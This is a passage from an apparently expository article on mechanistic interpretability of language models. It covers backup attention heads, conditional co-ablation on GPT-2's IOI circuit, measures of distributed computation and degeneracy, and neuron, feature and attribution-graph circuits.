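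The 1,565 harmless lesions are not evidence of backups either. Forcing a transistor on has no effect when it would have been on anyway, and the test could not detect a fault that mattered only after the first picture.

The study is a weaker objection to circuit analysis than it might seem. Jonas and Kording say their lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the processor repeat a single operation. Interpretability researchers can do something close to this by choosing prompts that differ in one respect, as in the IOI task. They can also swap a part's activity between prompts to learn what information it carries and whether the behaviour depends on it.

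### Finding a fact and editing it

Even when an experiment finds where a model processes a fact, that may not be the best place to change it. One such experiment is causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Researchers add noise to a name, such as "Eiffel Tower", until the model no longer outputs the tower's location. They then restore the original activity in one place at a time to see where this brings the answer back. Other researchers had used causal tracing to decide which layers' weights to edit so that a model would give a new answer.

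In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared tracing with editing in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Tracing results were almost no help in choosing which MLP layer to edit, and edits often worked in layers where tracing had found little. Tracing results were somewhat related to editing success in one of several variants of the task, but knowing the layer's number was still far more useful.

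The two results are compatible. Tracing measures where restoring the original signal brings back the answer, while an edit only has to add a new signal strong enough to override the old one. Because every layer writes to the residual stream, an edit can do this at many layers. Success at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored in that layer.

Later work supports this reading but also suggests that some kinds of localization help. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) describe a case where edits seemed to confirm a localization, but well-chosen edits to random places worked as well as retraining the whole model. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) used more detailed knowledge of the mechanism to find the parts that look up facts. Edits to those parts held up better when they asked for the fact in another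 format or tried to reteach it to the model. How well an edit lasts may therefore be a better test of localization than whether it works at first.

### Removing the known part first

Researchers who already know part of a circuit can look for its backups by removing that part and testing what else has become important. Gong and colleagues turned this into a systematic search called conditional co-ablation. It starts with a known set of heads *S*. The researchers ablate every other head *u* twice, once with *S* in place and once with *S* removed, and compare the size of the two effects:

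score(*u*) = *E*(effect of removing *u* without *S*) − *E*(effect of removing *u* with *S*).

To measure the size of an effect, they use the change in every token's logit. If *v*ᵢ is the change for token *i* and *p*ᵢ is that token's probability in the intact model, then

*E* = average of Σᵢ *p*ᵢ(*v*ᵢ − *v̄*)², where *v̄* = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*v*ᵢ.

This is the variance of the changes in the logits, with likely tokens counting for more. It is zero if all the logits change by the same amount, which leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Calculating it doesn't require knowing the right answer.

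A backup scores above zero because it matters more once *S* is gone. A head scores zero if it is irrelevant or equally important with and without *S*. A counterweight that has less to oppose after the removal should score below zero, which helps distinguish it from a backup.

The score builds on the interaction terms. If either A or B is enough and *S* contains only A, the damage from removing B rises from 0 to 1 once A is removed, and that difference is their interaction term. When *S* has several members, the change in *u*'s effect on the logits is the sum of its interactions with every member, every pair of members and so on. Two ablations of *u* are therefore enough to measure the total, but not the separate terms.

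Gong and colleagues also prove that some backups are undetectable if each part is tested only in the intact model. Their example amounts to a network whose output is

*y* = *q* + (1 − *q*)*b*.

Here *q* is 1 while the known part is present and 0 after its removal, and *b* is the backup's activity, normally 1. While *q* = 1, the term with *b* vanishes and *y* is 1, so neither ablating the backup nor slightly changing its activity affects the output. An irrelevant part with the same activity would give identical results on both tests. Once *q* = 0, *y* equals *b*, so ablating the backup reduces the output to 0, while ablating the irrelevant part still has no effect.

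The proof covers only completely dormant backups, and only measurements of one part at a time: its activity, the effect of small changes to it and the effect of ablating it. It does not rule out finding backups in an intact model by comparing parts with one another or by studying the weights.

### Results on the IOI task

In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues used the three name movers as *S*. Removing them lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backup name movers rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, so interactions accounted for almost half of the joint damage.

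They then ranked the other 141 heads by score to see whether the eight backups were at the top. The usual measure is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup. A random ranking gives 0.5 on average.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ablating each head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best of the standard scores from the intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablating each head after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
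| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

An AUC of 0.941 means that, on average, about eight of the 133 other heads rank above each backup, compared with about 45 for the best standard score. Conditional co-ablation gives a good shortlist but does not cleanly separate the backups from the other heads. Some of its agreement with Wang and colleagues was built in, because they had identified the backups by removing the same three heads.

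Removing other heads did not reveal the same backups. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. Using these sets as *S* gave an average AUC of 0.40. Changes in normalization did not explain the result either, because fixing the normalization factors at their intact-model values raised the AUC to 0.983.

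In another test, which did not rely on the list of known backups, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and then held the eight highest-scoring heads at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the eight known backups and an average of 0.27 for random sets of heads. The highest-scoring heads therefore contributed more to the repair than the known backups did.

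However, ranking heads by how closely their activity follows that of the name movers, which requires no ablation, nearly matched the AUC, at 0.93. Removing the heads this method selected reproduced the effect of removing the known backups less well, but its AUC suggests that real backups can be detected at least partly in an intact model. GPT-2 small's backups are already somewhat active before anything is removed, contributing 0.57 to the logit difference.

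### Other mechanisms and models

Outside this circuit the evidence is weaker. Gong and colleagues ran 12 tests on four types of mechanism, including induction and the S-inhibition heads, and compared each head's score with how much repair was lost when they held that head fixed. The two were positively related in 11 of the tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

They also tried the method on induction in eight models from six families other than GPT-2. In all eight, adding the heads it selected to an incomplete circuit worked better than adding the same number of random heads. The selected heads also worked better than each model's next strongest induction heads, a stricter control, in five of the eight models. A result at least that good would occur by chance 36% of the time. The comparison with random heads shows that the method finds relevant heads, but it is not strong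 evidence that they are backups. Rushing and Nanda had noticed no self-repair for induction heads, so induction may also have been a poor task for finding backups.

### What remains out of reach

Conditional co-ablation starts from a known set of parts, but ablating parts one at a time may not identify that set if every part of the circuit has a backup. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring each head's direct effect on the answer, which revealed the name movers even though removing them did little damage. This method works less well for earlier parts, which affect the answer only through other parts.

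The choice of starting set *S* can also hide a backup. Suppose that A alone is enough for a task, and so are B and C together. If *S* contains only A, removing it makes C essential, so C scores well. If *S* contains both A and B, removing them already makes the task fail, so removing C as well changes nothing and C scores zero.

A more serious problem arises if A has two backups, C and D, and either is enough. After A is removed, removing just C or just D has no effect because the other remains, so both score zero. This is the original problem repeated among the backups, and it would be more common in larger models if they do have more alternatives. The backups in GPT-2 small were easier to find because they share the work, so removing any one of them has some effect.

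Finding C and D would require testing pairs after removing A, and finding a longer list of alternatives would require testing larger groups. Gong and colleagues took about six minutes on one graphics processor to score the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B, with two ablations per head and 48 prompts. At that speed, testing every pair of heads would take about a day, every group of three about a year, and every group of four about 250 years.

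## Measures of distributed computation

Testing every group of heads in a large model would take centuries, so researchers need a number that summarizes how widely a behaviour is spread across the model. The proposed measures give conflicting results even for very small systems. Suppose any one of three heads can do a task alone in one system, while a second system needs all three. Only the first system can still do the task after losing a head. A measure of degeneracy should distinguish the two systems, but several well-known measures do not.

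### Counting parts

The simplest measure is the number of parts a researcher must ablate, most important first, before performance falls by a chosen share *q*:

*n*(*q*) = the smallest *m* for which *F*(*M* without its top *m* parts) ≤ (1 − *q*) *F*(*M*).

Venkatesh's counts for Pythia and Qwen2.5 use *q* = 80%. The measure takes little compute, since ranking the parts requires one ablation per part and counting them requires at most one more per part. For a model with 1,024 heads, this would take about six minutes at the speed Gong and colleagues reported.

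The result depends on *q* and on the score. In models of three sizes, *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examined a head that lowers the score of a repeated name and replaced the head's output with an average. The shares below are calculated from the reported logit differences.

| Parameters | Logit difference, intact | Logit difference, head replaced | Share lost | Accuracy, head replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
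| 160M | 3.79 | 1.13 | 70% | 77.7% |
| 410M | 3.09 | 1.34 | 57% | 90.0% |
| 1B | 3.23 | 1.63 | 49% | 99.3% |

With *q* at 50%, removing this head is enough in the two smaller models but not in the largest. Lowering *q* to 40% makes it enough in all three, so the trend disappears. Removing the head hardly reduces the largest model's accuracy.

Counting how many components must be ablated before a task fails also can't distinguish components that can replace one another from components that each contribute part of the result. The count is three if each of three heads could do the whole task alone, and it is also three if each head supplies a third of the score.

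The smallest sufficient set approaches the problem from the other side. It is the smallest set of parts that can do the task with everything else ablated. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) defines a version for directions in a layer's activity. Applied to a set of parts *C*, its measure of recovery is

Rec(*C*) = (*F*(*C*) − chance) / (*F*(*M*) − chance),

and the size of the smallest sufficient set is the lowest number of parts for which Rec(*C*) reaches a threshold ρ. If a model is right 90% of the time on a choice between two answers, a recovery of 0.8 means an accuracy of 82%.

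Nobody can try every set in a large model, so the size a search finds is only an upper bound on the smallest. How close it comes depends on the search. In *Logical subspace in LLMs*, a search that started from random directions never did better than guessing in most layers. Starting from the main directions of the layer's activity fixed this. Larger models have more candidate sets, so a search may miss the smallest one by a wider margin and make their circuits look more spread out than they are.

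The choice of score also matters. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms* (2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size and found cases where the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on new prompts. Even if a set of components is sufficient for reading out information, the model may not use that set. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) found that a simple classifier could detect a skill from a few coordinates of the residual stream, but ablating up to 256 of the most informative coordinates did not change the model's accuracy on that skill in any of the 32 cases tested.

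Both counts need a cut-off. The participation ratio avoids one by converting each part's contribution *a*ᵢ into a share *s*ᵢ of the total and calculating

PR = 1 / Σᵢ *s*ᵢ².

Four parts with equal shares give 1 / (4 × 0.25²) = 4. Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1 / (0.49 + 0.03), or about 1.9, so the behaviour is about as concentrated as if two equal parts produced it. Nearly all the computation goes into measuring the contributions, which takes one ablation per part, or a few passes through the model with a gradient-based estimate.

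The ratio is ambiguous when some parts oppose the answer. Suppose two heads each add 2 logits and a third subtracts 1, for a total of 3. Their shares of that total are 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3. The squares of these shares add up to 1, which gives a ratio of 1, or a single effective part. Using absolute values instead gives shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and a ratio of 2.8. The choice between signed and absolute shares would affect comparisons across Pythia models, because copy-suppression heads subtract far more from the answer in the smallest model that Gupta and colleagues tested than in the largest.

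Any error in the contributions also carries over to the ratio. If the contributions are measured by ablating one head at a time, all three heads in the system of alternatives score zero and the ratio is undefined.

### Dividing the credit

Game theory has a standard way to divide credit among parts that may cover for one another. Let *v*(*S*) be the network's performance when only the parts in *S* are intact. A researcher starts with every part ablated, restores the parts one at a time in some order, and records how much each one adds. A part's Shapley value is its average addition over all *n*! possible orders:

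φᵢ = (1/*n*!) Σ [*v*(parts before *i*, and *i*) − *v*(parts before *i*)].

Suppose that part A alone is enough for a task, and so are parts B and C together. Ablating any one of them does no damage. If all three are removed and then restored one at a time, the task first succeeds when A is restored in four of the six possible orders. In the order B, C, A it succeeds when C is restored, and in the order C, B, A when B is restored. A part's Shapley value is the fraction of orders in which restoring it first makes the task succeed, which is 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C. All three values are above zero, so the method detects all three parts.

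Shapley values add up to the network's whole performance, interchangeable parts receive equal credit, and a part that never affects performance receives none. If one score is the sum of two others, each part's Shapley value for that score is the sum of its values for the other two. *Who Does What in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that no other rule for dividing credit has all four properties. The same formula can divide credit among a model's inputs, as in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025).

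Neuroscientists came to the method because they were dissatisfied with single lesions. Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003), in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, questioned whether such lesions were enough to decipher even simple neuronal systems. Deutscher, Meilijson and colleagues raised the same doubt about studies that knock out one gene at a time. Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, then used Shapley values to combine the results of many joint lesions. They applied the method to a model of a neural system and to experiments that temporarily deactivated parts of a brain.

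*Who Does What in Deep Learning* applies it to units in trained deep networks, including one that generates pictures of faces. For that network, the researchers calculated each unit's contribution to the images instead of to a single score. This detail could help in studying degeneracy, because two units with equal overall contributions may affect different parts of the output.

A single Shapley value per part, however, can't distinguish alternatives from a chain. In both of the three-head systems each head receives 1/3. The reason is that the Shapley value splits every interaction equally among the parts involved. If *I*(*T*) is the interaction term for a set *T*, measured on the damage from ablation, then

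φᵢ = Σ *I*(*T*) / |*T*|, summed over all sets *T* that contain *i*.

With two heads, each head's Shapley value is the effect of removing it alone plus half of the interaction between them. If either head is enough for the task, the separate effect is 0 and the interaction is 1. If the task needs both, the separate effect is 1 and the interaction is −1. The Shapley value is 1/2 in both cases, so researchers also need the interaction terms to tell whether the heads are alternatives.

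Calculating exact values requires measuring the network's performance under every combination of lesions, or about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. The original versions of the method needed all of these measurements or an approximation of them, so Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2006) developed variants for large networks.

Sampling random orders makes the computation manageable. With 1,000 orders and 1,024 heads, a researcher would need about a million ablations, which would take roughly 50 hours at Gong and colleagues' speed. The sampling error in a head's value would be about 3% of the standard deviation of its contribution across orders. A harder problem is that every order begins with a network that has lost nearly all its heads. Many measurements therefore come from networks too damaged to do the task, and these reveal little about how the intact model works.

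### Information shared between parts

Tononi, Sporns and Edelman's measures of redundancy and degeneracy (1999) use mutual information, which is the reduction in uncertainty about one thing from knowing another. If *H* is uncertainty measured in bits, the mutual information between a group of parts *X* and an output *O* is

*I*(*X*; *O*) = *H*(*X*) + *H*(*O*) − *H*(*X*, *O*).

This quantity is the same in both directions, so it does not show whether the parts affect the output. Paclet and Duprat, who restate the measures, describe the remedy as injecting random noise into one group of parts at a time and measuring how much information about the noise reaches the output. In the formulas below, *I* stands for this causal version. Redundancy is the amount by which the parts' separate information exceeds their joint information:

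*R* = Σᵢ *I*(*X*ᵢ; *O*) − *I*(*X*; *O*).

Degeneracy compares groups of every size *k* with what they would carry if information grew in proportion to size. If ⟨*I*ₖ⟩ is the average information from groups of *k* parts out of *n*, then

*D* = Σₖ [⟨*I*ₖ⟩ − (*k*/*n*) *I*(*X*; *O*)].

Three imaginary systems of four parts show how the formulas behave. In one, a ring, each part carries two bits and shares one with each of its two neighbours.

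| System | Bits from one, two, three and four parts | *R* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent parts | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Four copies of one bit | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ring of overlapping parts | 2, 3.33, 4, 4 | 4 | 3.33 |

The ring comes closest to what biologists mean by degeneracy, and it has the highest *D*. But Paclet and Duprat go too far when they write that a fully redundant system has no degeneracy on this measure. They rewrite the formula as

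*D* = Σₖ [(*k*/*n*) *R* − ⟨*R*ₖ⟩],

where ⟨*R*ₖ⟩ is the average redundancy within groups of *k* parts, and say that the two terms cancel for exact copies. For the four copies in the table, the first term is 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3 as *k* rises, and the second is 0, 1, 2 and 3. The differences add up to 1.5.

The ring scores higher mainly because its parts carry more information in total. Per bit of that total, the copies score 1.5 and the ring 0.83, which reverses the ranking. A study that found a higher *D* in a larger model would therefore have to check whether its parts carry more information in total. When a system has only two parts, *D* is always half of *R*, so measuring it adds no information beyond *R*.

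Paclet and Duprat point out that the redundancy measure *R* is actually redundancy minus synergy, the information that parts provide only in combination. Suppose two parts both carry bit S, each also carries a random bit of its own, and the output reveals S and whether the two random bits match. Each part alone gives one bit of information about the output, and together they give two, so *R* = 0 even though the parts share one of those bits and provide the other only in combination.

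Researchers have tried to separate these quantities by splitting the information from two parts, A and B, into four pieces:

*I*(A and B; *O*) = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic.

The information A carries on its own is the redundant piece plus the piece unique to A, and likewise for B. That gives three measurable quantities for four unknowns, so the decomposition also needs a definition of redundancy, and researchers haven't agreed on one. In *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information*, Banerjee and Griffith (2015) proved that when the two sources are independent, no redundancy measure in one natural family, those based on the information the variables have in common, can keep all four pieces nonnegative.

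The number of pieces also grows rapidly, from 4 with two parts to 18 with three, 166 with four and 7,579 with five. Researchers applying the method to a network with hundreds of heads must therefore work with pairs or large blocks of heads.

Estimating the information inside a neural network is difficult even without splitting that information into parts. *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations based on Partial Information* (2022) describes methodological flaws in influential early attempts and avoids them by studying networks whose activations take only a limited set of values. Ordinary transformers have high-dimensional, nearly continuous activations, and the number of samples an estimate needs grows quickly with the number of dimensions.

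An estimate can also go wrong when some parts don't vary. *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* calculated *D* for networks of ten on-off nodes. Cutting connections implausibly raised the measured degeneracy, and the researchers suspected that the cause was nodes that had become isolated and stayed constant. When they gave every node a small chance of flipping at random, cutting connections lowered degeneracy as expected. Attention heads that attend only to the start of the text produce a nearly constant output, so they might cause similar errors.

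Calculating *D* in full also requires considering every subset of parts. Paclet and Duprat consider this impractical for about fifty parameters and propose grouping them into a few blocks that follow the known structure of the system. They acknowledge that different blocks give different values. Blocks would make the measure practical to compute for a transformer, but a researcher comparing two models would need equivalent blocks in both, which are hard to define when the models have different numbers of layers and heads.

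### Directions in parameter space

Other measures ignore parts altogether and ask how much freedom a network's parameters have. Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, define a "behavioral recovery rank" for this purpose. They start with a trained network whose parameters are θ\* and measure how far its outputs move when the parameters change to θ:

*L*(θ) = average over inputs *x* of ½‖*f*(*x*; θ) − *f*(*x*; θ\*)‖².

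The curvature of *L* at θ\* shows which directions in parameter space affect behaviour most. Matveev and colleagues rank the directions by curvature and rebuild the network from a reference point θ₀, which is either zero or the weights before training, using only the top *k* of them:

θₖ = θ₀ + Πₖ(θ\* − θ₀),

where Πₖ keeps the part of the change that lies along those directions. The recovery rank is the smallest *k* at which the rebuilt network reaches a set level of performance.

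In one experiment, a fixed "teacher" network generated the data and "student" networks of various widths learned to imitate it. Until students were as wide as the teacher, the recovery rank rose by 10.8 directions for each added neuron (21 parameters). Beyond that width it rose by only 1.7 per neuron, but three standard pruning methods still had to keep more parameters as the students grew. Most of the extra size in these wide students therefore seems spare when measured by recovery rank, but much of it seems to be used when measured by pruning. Matveev and colleagues infer that the spare freedom lies in combinations of many weights, so methods that delete single weights or neurons can't remove it.

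The rank did not level off under tight performance tolerances. It also did not level off on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where it grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Matveev and colleagues take this as a sign that widening the networks added directions that matter for behaviour. But the wider networks were hardly more accurate, so it is unclear what those directions contributed.

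The result also depended on how the directions were ordered. Ordering them by curvature and by how far training had moved the network along each one roughly halved the rank in the teacher experiment. Rescaling a network's units can also change which directions come first, even when the network's outputs stay the same.

Storing the directions for a large model would take a very large amount of space, because each direction contains as many numbers as the model has parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, 1,000 directions at two bytes per number would take 14 terabytes. Matveev and colleagues therefore tested only small networks.

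The local learning coefficient measures freedom without choosing directions. Let *V*(ε) be the volume of parameter settings near θ\* whose loss is within ε of the minimum. Then

λ = lim (ε → 0) ε · d log *V*(ε)/dε.

If the loss is *w*², *V* is proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2. If the loss is *w*⁴, the valley is flatter and λ = 1/4. In the simplest case λ is half the number of parameters that matter, and a lower value means the parameters have more freedom to vary. λ also captures shapes that curvature misses. The loss *w*₁²*w*₂² is zero along both axes, and where they cross its curvature is zero in every direction, which would suggest that neither parameter matters, but λ there is 1/2.

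Bushnaq and colleagues identify three obstacles to using λ for interpretability. Two networks can have the same average loss but compute different functions, and λ would not distinguish them. λ is also defined only at a minimum of the loss, which real training seldom reaches. And because ε shrinks to zero, λ reflects only parameter changes that have no effect at all, not those that have almost none. Their effective parameter count avoids the first two obstacles by comparing outputs with those of the original network, and the third by keeping ε above zero.

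The value of λ then depends on ε. For the loss *c*²*w*² + *w*⁴ with a small *c*, λ is about 1/2 when ε is far below *c*⁴ and about 1/4 when ε is far above it. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest setting ε near the variation between networks trained from different random weights, but they consider the choice an open problem.

Neither measure shows how parts are arranged. In a parallel system, two weights each pass along half of a signal, so that *y* = (*w*₁ + *w*₂)*x*. In a chain, the signal passes through both weights in turn, so that *y* = *w*₁*w*₂*x*. The output stays the same if one parallel weight rises as much as the other falls, or if one chain weight doubles while the other halves. Both systems have two parameters, one degree of freedom and an effective count of 1. If both chain weights are 1 and both parallel weights are 1/2, the recovery rank from a reference point of zero is also 1 in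 each. But ablating one weight halves the parallel system's output and reduces the chain's output to zero.

A completely dormant backup has no effect on the intact network, so changing its weights slightly does not change the outputs. Both measures would count those weights as spare, just like weights that do nothing under any circumstances. A network with a lot of freedom in parameter space may therefore have many backups or none.

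Duplicate features are easier to find directly. *Defining and Measuring Feature Diversity through the Lens of Category Theory* (2023) merged features that were functionally equivalent within a network and found that the larger networks it tested had learned more redundant features. A test for equivalence would miss degenerate parts, which share one function but differ in others.

### Opposite rankings

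The table shows several of the measures for the two systems of three heads. For *R* and *D*, each head is on or off with equal probability, and the output is whether the task succeeds.

| Measure | Any one of three is enough | All three are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ablations until the task fails | 3 | 1 |
| Smallest sufficient set | 1 | 3 |
| Participation ratio of Shapley values | 3 | 3 |
| Redundancy *R* | −0.13 bits | −0.13 bits |
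| Degeneracy *D* | −0.11 bits | −0.11 bits |

The alternatives look more distributed by ablation count, while the chain looks more distributed by smallest sufficient set. The remaining measures, *R* and *D*, give both systems the same score because exchanging "on" with "off" and "success" with "failure" turns one system into the other, and information does not depend on labels. Both scores are even negative for a system with two spare heads. Ablation count and the size of the smallest sufficient set are more useful together, since alternatives would produce a large ablation count and a small sufficient set.

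Different measures can rank models' localization in opposite orders, even when contributions simply add up. Suppose ten heads in model X each supply 10% of a logit difference, while in model Y one head supplies 50% and 500 others supply 0.1% each. The participation ratio is 10 for X and about 4 for Y, so Y looks more localized. But X looks more localized when we count the heads needed for 90% of the effect, which is nine in X and 401 in Y. The behaviour would be easier to disable in Y but much easier to explain fully in X.

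### Designing a scaling study

Researchers would have to train their own models to isolate the effect of size, using the same data, tokenization, training method and attention design throughout. Existing model families change several things at once, including the number of parameters and the number of heads. To separate these two factors, researchers could train one series of models that grows with a fixed number of heads and another that adds heads as it grows. They would need several models of each size, trained from different random weights, because measured head counts vary between training runs. They could also report the measures that Huang and colleagues developed for comparing separately trained networks, but these can't replace tests for alternatives within each model.

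It is less obvious when in training to compare the models. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues tracked effective rank in OLMo and Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Effective rank is roughly the number of dimensions a model's representations occupy. During pretraining, it went through three phases, starting with a rapid collapse. If large and small models pass through such phases at different times, comparing them at the same training step could make a difference in phase look like an effect of size. Comparing them twice, once after equal amounts of text and once at equal loss, would expose this.

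All the models should do the task well on the same prompts, with similar starting scores, because a weak starting score makes a circuit look small. To make the damage equal, the ablated heads should account for the same share of each model's logit difference, and the ablations should be at the same dose. In models with grouped-query attention, each ablation should disable one head instead of a whole group.

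Researchers should report the number of parts in the circuit (*n*), the total number in the network (*N*) and the share *n*/*N*, at several thresholds. They should also estimate the exponent α in *n* ∝ *N*^α, with its margin of error, because it is more informative than either the count or the share.

Single ablations would have to be accompanied by joint ones. For a group of parts *K*, the share of the damage that appears only when they go together is

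1 − Σᵢ *d*(*i*) / *d*(*K*).

The share is 47% for the name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small, based on figures from Gong and colleagues. Nobody has reported it for matched models of different sizes. Testing all 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three in a group of 20 heads would take about four minutes at Gong and colleagues' speed. Random groups from the same layers would serve as a control. Researchers should also check that the parts that respond support the right answer once the original signal is gone, to distinguish alternatives from counterweights.

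Finally, researchers should also test the alternatives on prompts that were not used to find them. If two sets of heads can replace each other on the original prompts, they could change the wording, the names or the task and ablate each set again. The sets would count as degenerate only if ablating them had different effects under some of these conditions.

Paclet and Duprat suggest varying the output as well. For a simulated arm, they propose calculating degeneracy once for muscle activity and once for the resulting movement. They expect a higher value for movement, because many patterns of force move the arm in the same way. Similarly, many patterns of logits lead a language model to choose the same word. When *Copying Before Suppression* replaced the suppressing head in its 1-billion-parameter model, the logit difference fell by half, but accuracy in choosing between the names fell by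 at most 0.7 percentage points, if at all.

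## Heads, neurons and learned features as units in very large models

How distributed a computation appears can depend on which parts are measured. Suppose a behaviour depends only on the average activity of 100 equally active neurons. Zeroing one neuron lowers the average by 1%, so the behaviour looks spread over 100 parts. But the average is also a single direction in the layer's activity, and removing that direction would abolish the behaviour. Both descriptions are correct, so a claim that functions spread out in larger networks is incomplete unless it specifies the units.

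In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B were about 100 times smaller when they were made of MLP neurons rather than coordinates of the MLP layers' outputs. Earlier research had often used the output coordinates. An MLP layer computes the activity of its neurons, multiplies these values by a matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. Each neuron therefore writes along one fixed vector, which normally has an entry in every output coordinate, so even a single neuron's contribution looks spread over thousands of coordinates. The network also applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Arora and colleagues suggest that this encourages meaningful quantities to line up with neurons, whereas nothing ties them to the output coordinates.

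They measured faithfulness as the share of the intact model's logit difference that remained when every neuron outside the circuit was set to its average value, and completeness as the share that remained when only the circuit was ablated. Zero on both scales is the logit difference with every neuron averaged, so a perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons came close to both scores. The near-zero completeness score means that the remaining neurons could not act as backups and restore the behaviour once those 200 were ablated.

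Circuit size also depended on how the researchers ranked the neurons. With the usual gradient-based method, neuron circuits were somewhat larger than circuits of learned features. The difference disappeared with a method that treats the network's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers while computing gradients.

### Learned features and attribution graphs

Researchers turned to learned features because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, is one explanation. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out others. For example, a network might store its features in perpendicular directions that don't line up with its neurons. Each neuron would then respond to several features even though the network had enough dimensions for all of them.

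A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such features from a layer's activity *x*. It computes

*f* = *g*(*W*(*x* − *b*) + *c*),

where *W*, *b* and *c* are learned and *g* is usually a function that sets negative values to zero. It then rebuilds *x* as a sum of learned directions, each weighted by one entry of *f*. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active entries. There are normally more features than neurons, which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, call an overcomplete basis. A pattern involving most of a layer's neurons might therefore need only a few dozen features.

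A transcoder has a similar structure but predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so it can replace the layer's computation. In the cross-layer version that Ameisen and colleagues used, a feature reads from one layer and can write to all later layers. A signal that the model builds up over several layers may then appear as a single feature, which makes the computation look more compact.

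An attribution graph uses these features to describe a model's computation on one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the possible outputs and the transcoder's errors. Its connections show how strongly each node directly affects another when attention patterns and normalization are held fixed. The graph therefore shows what information attention heads moved but not why they attended where they did.

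Lindsey and colleagues' best-known graph shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly, but more weakly. To check the graph, the researchers suppressed groups of features and compared the effects with the graph's predictions. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

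These interventions are good evidence that the Texas features can control the answer, but they do not measure how much those features normally contribute to it. To suppress a group of features, the researchers set them to a negative multiple of their normal activity. In terms of Ahmad and colleagues' dose, this reverses the signal rather than removing it.

The evidence for compact circuits also comes from the prompts where the method worked best. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The computations behind the others may be more distributed, or the transcoder may lack the features needed to describe them. Comparisons between models are uncertain too, because larger sets of features often split a broad feature into several narrow ones, so the number of features can rise without any change in the model. This uncertainty applies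 to the finding that Haiku shares more features across languages than a smaller model does.

Arora and colleagues reproduced the capitals case in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, using neurons instead of learned features. Small sets of neurons represented intermediate steps, such as going from a city to its state, and changing their activity changed the answer. So at least in that model, the compactness did not depend on a transcoder.

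Goel, Gurnee and colleagues found an even more compact cause in Claude 3.5 Haiku (Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, 2025). They gave the model 129 two-option multiple-choice questions. It answered all of them correctly, but only 48.1% when a sentence before the question suggested that the user would use the answer to do harm. Features for harm and refusal were reducing certain heads' attention to the correct option. Pushing a single refusal feature in the negative direction restored accuracy to 93%. This feature is a single unit in the researchers' dictionary, but it could correspond to activity across many neurons, and a search that ablated neurons one at a time might have missed it.

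### Sparse on one prompt, dense across all of them

A description of the whole model is much harder to produce than a graph for one prompt, because it cannot leave out the connections that a particular prompt does not use. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) explains the difficulty. If one feature writes along a direction *d* and another reads along a direction *e*, the connection between them has strength *d* · *e*. Features in superposition are not all at right angles, so many of these products are nonzero even when the features are unrelated. Olah and colleagues call such connections interference weights.

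The network that stored five features as a pentagon in two dimensions is a simple case. If its feature directions have length 1, each feature connects to itself with strength 1, to its two neighbours with strength cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and to the other two with strength cos 144° ≈ −0.81. Of the 25 connections, only the five that connect a feature to itself do what the network was trained to do.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They used a transcoder with 4,096 features and wrote out every connection among tokens, positions, features and outputs, which expanded the model to about 331 million weights. For the token "IN", the largest direct weight to an output favoured "utions", which never followed "IN" in the training data, so the weight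 could only make predictions worse.

Turner and colleagues then removed weights, starting with those estimated to affect the model's output least. Removing the weakest 70% raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats (the unit of loss used here), and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But performance was much worse when only 1% of the weights remained, roughly the original parameter count. In a random sample, 47.6% of the weights lowered the loss on average. The researchers estimate that 2.43% of the weights would account for 90% of the total benefit. That is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model.

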